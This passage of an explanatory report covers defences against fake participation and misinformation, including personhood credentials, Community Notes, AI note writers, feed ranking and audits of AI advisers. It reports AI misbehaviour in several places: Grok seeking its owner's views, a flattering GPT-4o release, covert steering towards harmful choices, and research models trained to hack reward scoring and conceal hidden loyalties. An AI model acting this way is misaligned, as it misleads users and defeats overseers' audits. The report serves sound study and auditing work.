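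Another problem is that many people can't easily get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to keep one. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, and making sure everyone has some way to use essential services. A consultation could also accept answers on paper or in person.

Some real people will still be rejected by mistake. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026) argues, for age checks, that an institution owes anyone it wrongly excludes an explanation and a way to appeal. Allowing appeals conflicts with deleting personal data promptly, because an appeal needs some record of what happened.

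A government that issued credentials would also gain the power to refuse them to its critics, or to secretly create thousands for accounts it controls. Having several independent issuers limits the harm from refusals. Audits and published software could expose some abuses, but the privacy that stops an issuer from tracking real people also makes it hard for outsiders to spot accounts that the issuer invented. Publishing the number of credentials issued would reveal a million extra credentials in a small country, but not 1,000.

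There are commercial interests as well. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose co-founder Sam Altman also co-founded the company that developed World. The paper discloses this and says it doesn't endorse World.

Rented identities are the hardest problem. On Idena, an earlier personhood system, people rented out their accounts to operators who controlled many at once. *zk-X509* (2026) concludes that no cryptography can stop a willing person from lending a credential. Short expiry dates and repeated checks on the holder make renting less convenient. *BioBind* (2026) describes World's face check, which runs on the user's phone, and a draft design for another that would run on a secure cloud server. The cloud version would be more secure but less private, because it would expose the raw face data to the software on that server. Legal penalties may deter people from lending a credential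 based on a government document.

At a hypothetical price of $20 per credential, 1,000 fake supporters would cost the lobbying firm $20,000. That might stop a hobbyist, but it is trivial for companies planning a merger worth billions. But the firm would also have to recruit 1,000 people, and any of them might talk to a journalist.

### Choosing whom to ask

A regulator that wants to know how many people oppose the merger can draw 1,000 names at random from an address register, post each person a single-use code and accept one answer per code. Fake participants can't volunteer because the regulator chooses whom to ask. If the register contains a million addresses and the lobbying firm controls 1,000 of them, the sample will include about one of the firm's addresses on average. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends random selection for this reason, and the same principle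 protects citizens' assemblies. The paper adds that these methods still need some check on who is taking part.

If 70% of the public opposes the merger and everyone in the sample replies, the result will usually fall within three points of the truth. But many people won't reply. Suppose 40% of opponents answer but only 20% of supporters do. The regulator would then receive 280 answers against the merger and 60 in favour, and would estimate opposition at 82%, even though none of the answers were fake. The regulator would need to send reminders and adjust for the kinds of people who didn't answer. Someone who received a code could also let a chatbot fill in the survey. Sending interviewers to people's homes would prevent this, but it would cost much more.

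A random sample probably won't include the one engineer who knows that the merged company plans to shut down a competitor's service. Open consultations are better at finding such facts, so a regulator could use them to collect evidence and use random samples to measure opinion. Officials would then have less reason to care how often the same argument appeared, although they would still have to find the good arguments among the submissions.

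### Letters written with AI help

Many people have good reasons to use AI when they write to an official, such as limited fluency in the language or little time. Schroeder and colleagues think such tools could widen participation if people disclose using them and don't impersonate anyone. Participation is fake when nobody chose to express the view, or when one person pretends to be many. Officials can't detect this from a letter's wording or from a watermark in it.

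| How the letter came about | Is it fake? | What could reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen asks a chatbot to draft it, then edits and sends it | No | Nothing to reveal |
| A citizen clicks a button on a campaign site, and AI writes a unique letter | No, but it took little effort | The campaign discloses its method |
| An operator uses a real person's name without permission | Yes | The official contacts that person |
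| An operator invents the sender | Yes | A personhood credential or address check |
| An operator rents a real person's credential | Yes | No reliable test |

Officials can therefore distinguish most AI-assisted messages from most fake ones by checking who sent a message and asking that person to confirm it. They still won't know how much the sender cares. A long, well-argued letter used to suggest that a voter had put in time and thought, but AI can now write one in seconds for somebody who barely follows the issue. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* warns that officials could misread public opinion for this reason even if every sender is real. A legislator who wants to know how strongly people feel may learn more from seeing who comes to a public meeting.

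## Adding corrections and context to what people read

Removing fake accounts doesn't stop false claims, because real people spread them too. If the merging companies falsely announce that foreign regulators have approved their deal, thousands of genuine customers and shareholders may repeat it. One defence is to put a correction or missing context next to the claim. The best-studied such system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, in which users write the corrections and other users decide which ones everybody sees.

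### How X chooses which notes to show

Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. When Twitter began testing the system in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, a rule that an organised group could exploit. X now uses bridging, which means favouring content that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. The underlying model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out in *Birdwatch*, predicts how each person will rate each note:

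predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Every hour, the software recalculates the values that best fit the ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, but it assigns viewpoints with opposite signs to people who keep disagreeing about notes, and in practice these match left and right closely. If people approve of a note because it suits their side, the last term absorbs their approval. The helpfulness score is what remains after allowing for viewpoint and leniency. X shows a note if that score is at least 0.40, the note's own viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks, as Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*.

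Suppose two notes respond to the companies' post. One calls the companies liars who would say anything to get their monopoly. The other links to the foreign regulator's register, which lists the case as open. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the overall average is 0.4, every rater has a leniency of 0, and the two camps are at −1 and +1.

All 88 raters from the first camp mark the angry note helpful, and all 12 from the second mark it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because they give 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The note's helpfulness is too low to pass, although 88% of raters liked it. The plain note gets 60 ratings from one camp and 40 from the other, and 85% of the raters in each camp find it helpful. Its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so it passes. Both notes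 would have qualified under the old 84% rule.

A note also needs plenty of ratings. The software pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, as if each note had started with about nine extra ratings that gave it no credit. According to Laprevotte, the effect is roughly:

adjusted score = raw score × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

With 100 ratings, the plain note's score drops from 0.45 to 0.41, which is still enough. With 40, it would drop to 0.37, and the note would not be published until 72 people had rated it equally well. This adjustment stops a few early enthusiasts from publishing a bad note, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the main model's other checks. A third of them would have qualified with enough extra ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get them, since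 44% of the older notes in this group received no usable ratings after their first day.

### What notes change, and how late they arrive

Notes seem to correct beliefs. Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned representative samples of Twitter users to see misleading posts with or without a note. The notes that the algorithm selected made people less likely to agree with the posts' claims, by about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other large studies. In a later experiment, described in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), people trusted notes more than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics. That may only show that people prefer an explanation to a label. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment didn't include explanations written by professionals.

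Findings on whether notes reduce spread appear to conflict. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced spread by about 60% on average. But when Chuai's team studied the platform-wide introduction of notes, they found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, the post's total spread falls by about 9%. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of misleading X posts for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. It found that 74% of these posts never displayed the note.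 If the posts were otherwise similar, a 9% cut for the other 26% would reduce the total spread of all these posts by only about 2.4%.

X showed about 11% of the notes that people and AI systems proposed between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Up to January 2025, the average delay before a note appeared was 26 hours. Laprevotte's newer data suggest that long waits persist, since the slowest tenth of the published notes he compared took more than 35 hours.

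Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to be published, because bridging requires agreement that is hard to reach on those subjects. During the riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain in 2024, five prominent accounts that pushed false information published 1,060 posts, one of which received a note. The accounts' posts had more than 430 million views. Research that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue submitted to the Oversight Board found that about half of notes dealt with "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often stayed unpublished. An accurate note on a bitterly contested merger could also go unpublished.

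Notes also have side effects. They roughly double the odds that an author deletes a misleading post, but they provoke angrier replies and can bring the author more attention and followers.

### Notes written by AI

If notes are scarce and slow, AI can write more of them. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes but left the rating to people, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues partly credit AI writers for the increase. They belong to X's own Community Notes team, and most of their paper describes a bot they built, the Community Writer.

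The bot collects posts on which users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether something is true. A model predicts which posts could get a note that raters approve. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject the weak drafts. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail, so that volunteers don't waste time on them. In June 2026 the bot wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

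AI seems to have added to human work more than replaced it. Among posts that displayed a note, 42% had proposals only from AI systems and 30% had proposals only from people.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a more independent test. Over three months, Li and Bakker published 1,614 notes from their own AI writer and used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average. Centrists rated them about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was smallest on the right. The advantage was negligible on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

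Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human ones.

The delay comes partly from X's rules, which let AI writers work on a post only after users have signalled that it may mislead. In June 2026, the typical post was three hours old when it entered the largest pool of posts available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. Writing notes faster can't recover that time, and a finished note must still wait for human raters.

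### Meta's version and professional fact-checking

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and introduce notes based on X's published algorithm. Under the old programme, outside organisations investigated claims and Meta acted on their verdicts, as it still does in many other countries.

| | Community notes | Fact-checking for Meta |
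|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Volunteers who usually disagree | Staff of an outside organisation |
| Delay | 26 hours after the post on average (X, to January 2025) | Four days after a claim first appeared (median for fact-checking organisations, 2022 US midterms) |
| Copies of a false post | Each one needs its own note | Software can label matching posts |
| Effect on reach | Meta doesn't restrict the post | Meta may show the post to fewer people |
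| Opinions and politicians' posts | Open to notes | Exempt |

Labelling copies greatly increases how much content a correction system can cover. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta's US users produced in a year and a half with the 49 million pieces of content that received fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in the argument. The two markets also differ in size, but even a generous adjustment for that would leave the EU figure several hundred times larger.

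Meta says it labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. It publishes about 240 notes a day, which would imply that it used to label only about 120 posts a day with fact-checks. Meta applies about 135,000 labels a day in Europe, so its US figure probably leaves out copies that were labelled automatically.

Community notes also cover different claims from those that fact-checkers cover. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that, of the posts debunked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP, only 3.0% on Instagram and 20.5% on X also carried a note. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined 6,519 notes collected from Meta's platforms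 before the 2026 midterm elections and classified about a quarter as political. Some of these corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to fact-check, but many others offered opinions or unnecessary background.

Small, politically balanced groups of laypeople can match professional fact-checkers in accuracy, and medical reviewers found that about 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But note writers rely on professional fact-checkers, who are among their most-cited sources, so the Oversight Board expects cuts to fact-checking to damage notes too.

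Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, without showing the notes to the public. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Mündges complains that Meta hasn't said what result would count as a failure.

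### Whether someone could capture the system

A company that wants to keep a damaging note off its post only has to hold the note's rating below the threshold for a day or two, until most readers have moved on. In simulations cited by the Oversight Board, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Publishing a false note is harder because it needs approval from raters with opposing viewpoints, but attackers could spend months making their accounts appear to hold opposing views and then use them all to approve the note.

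Changing the algorithm can make it harder for a few accounts to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. Laprevotte proposes an additional rule that would publish a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five earlier published notes on each of eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters in each camp. On X's past data, the rule would have published 39% more notes. One established account could have suppressed 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%, but five such accounts could have got 17.7% published, up from 4.0%.

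Personhood credentials would make it harder for one operator to control many raters, but they wouldn't help with a majority's sincere prejudice. X reduces viewpoint to a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says this is to avoid reading too much into limited data. Where politics also divides along religious, ethnic or caste lines, one number may miss the division that matters. Two groups that disagree about almost everything else might both approve of a misleading note about a minority they dislike, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

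The AI note writers are another possible target. Somebody could train a bot to select evidence that favours one side while sounding neutral, and the Oversight Board adds that bots built on similar data may make all notes alike. Meta requires a person to submit every note, although that person may use AI. On X, a more immediate worry is that the company that runs the platform also runs the bot that wrote half of the notes on display in June 2026. Human raters can reject a biased note but can't rate one the bot never wrote. People can still write the missing note themselves, and anyone can inspect the bot's published code.

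Outsiders can check X's system only because X releases its ratings and scoring code. Meta has promised comparable data, but by November 2026 it had published only a page of recent notes, so Mantzarlis had to build his own archive from the data feed behind that page.

### Four tools that would go further

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how AI could extend this kind of help beyond a few social media platforms. Four of its five proposals are aids for readers. The fifth, testing how honest AI systems are, concerns AI advisers.

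| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Estimated cost | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes across the web | Any web page, plus readers' past reactions to notes | A short card beside a misleading claim | $0.01 to $0.10 per short post | AI note-writers work on X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | An article and the works it cites | Underlined passages with one-line explanations | At least $1 per hour of reading, perhaps hundreds | Early assessment tools, not yet built smoothly into reading |
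| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past statements | Scores for facts, predictions and promises | From cents to hundreds of dollars per person | Early prototypes |
| Tracing claims to evidence | A claim and the documents behind it | A map of sources, with a reliability score for each link | No figure given | Parts proposed as first projects |

A classifier would predict which context notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, and a browser would show those immediately instead of waiting for votes. Readers' later reactions would correct the classifier. This avoids the delay, but it replaces people's judgments with a prediction of them. The cost is low for popular posts because it is spread over many readers. At 10 cents a post, a note shown to 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader.

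Rhetoric highlighting would flag text that misleads without containing an outright falsehood, such as an article that quotes half a sentence from a regulator. The software would split the article into explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages it cites, and look for problems such as selective quotation or loaded language. It would mark even minor problems, but only with a subtle underline, and would avoid repeating the same flag too often. The cost rises quickly because the software checks every sentence. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences an hour. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each, would use 3 million tokens an hour. Forethought concludes that this is too expensive for most people to run all the time, but could be worthwhile for widely read or high-stakes text.

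A reliability tracker would collect a chief executive's statements, pick out claims with dates attached, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources and the rest against what happened later. A reader could learn, for example, that the executive is usually right about technology but has promised "no job losses" before three mergers and broken the promise each time. Vague statements would be hard to score. People may also delete old claims or stop saying anything interesting, and unreliable people would have good reason to sue or launch rival ratings.

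The last and most ambitious tool would show what evidence supports a sentence, much as provenance data can show which camera took a picture. It would break documents into single claims, follow each citation backwards, guess at links that the author left out, and check for sources that merely cite one another. For example, it might trace a claim that foreign regulators have approved a merger from a news story to a press release, and from there to a lawyer who said that approval was likely. Errors would build up with each link. If the software handled each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get a whole chain of five right only 77% of the time.

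Forethought reports no user tests of any of these tools, and it regards adoption as a bigger obstacle than technology. The tools do the most good if many people use them, but few people will seek them out. Forethought therefore proposes building them into platforms and browsers, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. Community Notes supports the first approach, since readers on X see notes without installing anything. It is less clear whether reaching only journalists and officials would be enough.

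Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a change in incentives. If lies reliably made people look bad, fewer people would tell them. An older experiment provides some evidence for this. In 2012 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random selection of US state legislators, reminding them that fact-checkers were watching and that a bad rating could hurt them. Those legislators were less likely than the others to receive a negative rating or public criticism of their accuracy during the campaign, although such episodes were rare in every group.

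### Conversations that correct false beliefs

A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for a belief, whereas a note is the same for every reader. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, far more than among people who chatted about a neutral topic, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

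Later experiments repeated the result and suggested that people changed their minds because of what the model told them, not because they deferred to a machine. Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, which made no significant difference. In another follow-up, the conversations lost most of their effect when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence.

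False facts can also persuade people. In experiments that Costello and colleagues released in early 2026, GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief. These conversations therefore protect people only if whoever is using the model wants it to be accurate. Earlier research on such dialogues also found that they don't make people better at judging the next false claim.

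Researchers paid the people in these experiments to have a conversation. Without payment, a convinced believer may never start one, although many X users already choose to ask Grok whether posts are true.

### Changing what the feed shows

Ranking decides which posts people see, so a better ranking could limit a false claim's reach from the start, without anyone having to write a correction. Most platforms rank posts higher when they are likely to get a reaction. A bridging feed would favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide.

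Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a related idea during the 2024 US election campaign, using a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. People whose feeds had these posts moved down felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had them moved up felt about 2 points colder.

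The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray at the University of California, Berkeley, assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the alternatives, which included bridging approaches, reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, but they had no detectable effect on how much people knew about the news. People spent slightly more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit, so a ranking that reduces hostility doesn't always reduce use of the platform.

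Simply switching off the ranking algorithm doesn't achieve much. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and neither their political knowledge nor their polarisation changed detectably.

The ranking of posts can still change people's opinions. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic one made their views on several issues more conservative. Switching existing users of the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift their views back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

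## Testing AI advisers for bias

Many people will ask an AI adviser whether the merger in Hadshar's story is good for the country, rather than look for notes or posts about it. The conversation is private, so nobody else can correct the answer, and a single user can't tell whether a favourable answer reflects the evidence or the interests of the adviser's maker. A tester can often find out by asking thousands of questions and changing one detail at a time.

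### How an adviser comes to favour someone

A company can deliberately build a preference into a model through training or through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed Grok's "white genocide" messages on an employee's unauthorised change to that prompt. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in June 2026 in which Grok's answers leaned left more often than right, but on trans rights Grok argued only the right-leaning side, which is Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that somebody intervened, although Grok's agreement with Musk can't prove it.

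An AI model can also develop a loyalty that nobody planned. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt.

Commercial training signals are a subtler cause of bias. Companies train models partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This bias favoured whatever the user already thought. There appears to be no documented case of commercial training leading an adviser to defend its maker's business deals.

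Outsiders can plant propaganda in the web pages that chatbots learn from or search. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. In a later study in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, four chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation in only 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Planted propaganda may therefore work best for obscure claims, such as an invented statement by a foreign regulator.

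Governments can apply pressure too. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

### What slanted advice does to users

Ordinary chatbots can shift opinions without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in reply to simple questions. The summaries changed readers' social and political opinions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) points out that this happened even when the summaries were accurate.

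AI can influence people's attitudes without a conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 Americans saw mock search pages on one of four disputed topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. People's attitudes and support for policies moved towards the summary's position, and attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top.

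In 2025, Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with either a neutral AI assistant or one that secretly steered them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62% of people with the steering assistant shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. Also giving the steering assistant a set of psychological tactics barely changed the result (60%).

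*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports two experiments with about 300 Democrats and Republicans, who didn't know whether their chatbot had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. They formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics in one experiment and divided a budget between four areas of government in the other. Members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. People who said they knew more about AI moved less. The experiments used only one model and measured only immediate effects, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

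In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with AI models that had not been told to persuade them. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

These effects are larger than the almost undetectable one that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert persuasion. This is probably partly because everyone in these experiments saw slanted material on the subject in question. But none of the experiments tested an adviser answering questions about its own maker.

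### Flip tests

In a flip test, the tester asks a model the same question twice, swapping the company, party or user involved. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes that independent evaluators run these tests where a developer has a commercial or political interest. They would check whether the model becomes more evasive, changes its tone or relies on different sources.

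For the merger, a tester might write 100 descriptions of proposed takeovers, each in two versions that differ only in whether the buyer named is the adviser's maker or a rival. Judges who can't see the names rate each of the adviser's answers from 0 (against the deal) to 100 (in favour). If the answers average 64 for the maker and 52 for the rival, the average gap is 12 points. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average gap is 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points. The average gap is six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

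The 12-point gap could still be fair, because the rival may have a worse record of keeping promises. The tester can check by putting the same 200 questions to an adviser from a company with no stake in either firm. If that adviser's answers average 57 for one firm and 53 for the other, about 4 of the 12 points may reflect a real difference between the two firms, and the other 8 still need explaining.

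Tests for political bias are already in regular use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A second AI model compares the two replies. A pair fails if, for example, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. The second model also records whether the tested model mentions opposing views and whether it refuses to help.

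### Sycophancy and calibration

A sycophancy test keeps the question the same and changes the information given about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put standard political survey questions to six models and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 questions that most divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' answers 70% to 77% of the time. That figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

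The leftward shift is smaller partly because a figure that starts at 77% can't rise by more than 23 points. The models' guesses about who was asking may also have contributed. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no identity and asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. A political score from a standard questionnaire may therefore partly reflect how the model responds to researchers.

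Sycophantic language doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. After people said which way they were leaning, some chatted with an AI model before deciding and others decided without it. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

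The AI's advice brought people closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome had expected it to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount some of the flattery and learn something from the facts and counterarguments that remain in the advice. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart. Users also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies gain little by making flattery stronger. Testers should therefore measure what people decide as well as what the model writes.

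Calibration tests check whether an adviser's confidence is justified. If it gives 70% to many different events, about 70% of them should happen. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. For example, an adviser might give a 90% chance to each of ten favourable predictions about its maker, such as that the merged company won't raise prices within a year, and a 60% chance to each of ten similar predictions about rivals. If six out of ten come true in each group, the score for the rivals is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. The score for the maker is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33, which is worse than always answering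 50%. If the true chances for the maker were 90% and the events were independent, six or fewer predictions would come true only about 1% of the time.

Scoring an adviser's predictions against outcomes could expose a bias that never involves a false statement of fact. But outcomes take time to arrive, and this method can't score value judgments, such as whether lower prices are worth the loss of a competitor. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) treats falsifiability as a requirement for trusting an AI adviser, alongside competence and intellectual virtues. Forethought suggests testing for bias more directly, by quizzing people on a topic after they have used an adviser. If they do worse than people who haven't used it, the adviser may be misleading them.

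### Audits for hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is an AI's trained tendency to secretly advance the interests of a person, company or state. An ordinary flip test could miss a loyalty that appears only in certain conditions, such as when the user works for a competition regulator. If the loyalty shows up in one of every 10,000 typical questions, a random test of 5,000 questions has about a 61% chance of missing it. An auditor who suspects the right topic, such as a merger, has a much better chance of finding it. If one in 20 questions on that topic triggers the loyalty, 100 such questions will almost certainly reveal it at least once.

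Auditors look for slanted answers, but also for whom a bias might benefit and what might trigger it. They question the model in many roles, search its training data for material that would teach it to favour someone, and examine its internal activity for concepts that don't belong in the answer.

Researchers can measure how well such tests work by giving a model a hidden aim and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train AI systems, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the aim. The team that failed could only send the model questions, like an ordinary customer, while the other three also had the model's weights and training data.

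*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, extended this approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly didn't reveal these behaviours. An AI investigator had some success in uncovering them, but this depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models trained not to disclose their behaviours were harder to audit, and tools that worked well by themselves often didn't help the investigator.

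Audits can therefore find some hidden loyalties, but a clean result is weak evidence that none exists. In these experiments, somebody knew there was something to find. A company that secretly planted a loyalty would also control the training data that auditors need, and the state disclosure laws don't give outsiders access to that data.

### What the published scores show

Most published tests of AI advisers concern party politics, not the interests of the companies that make the advisers. The table compares Anthropic's November 2025 test with the Washington Post's June 2026 test. The two tests covered different models from the same companies, and all of these models now have successors.

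| Company | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94% to 95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |
| Meta | 66% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% |
| Gab | Not tested | 50% |

The results look contradictory because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test mostly checks whether a model gives both sides equal help on request, while the Post asked political questions and classified the arguments in the answers. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty, but argue only against it when a user asks what it thinks. The Post's method is closer to how people would consult an adviser about the merger.

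Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but the grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two models sometimes differed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. The test covers five kinds of bias, such as presenting only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. That percentage includes responses on non-political topics, such as recipes and computer code,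 so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased. The test also left out web search, through which planted propaganda can reach an answer.

Independent tests suggest that sources matter a great deal. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four leading chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nine in ten answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

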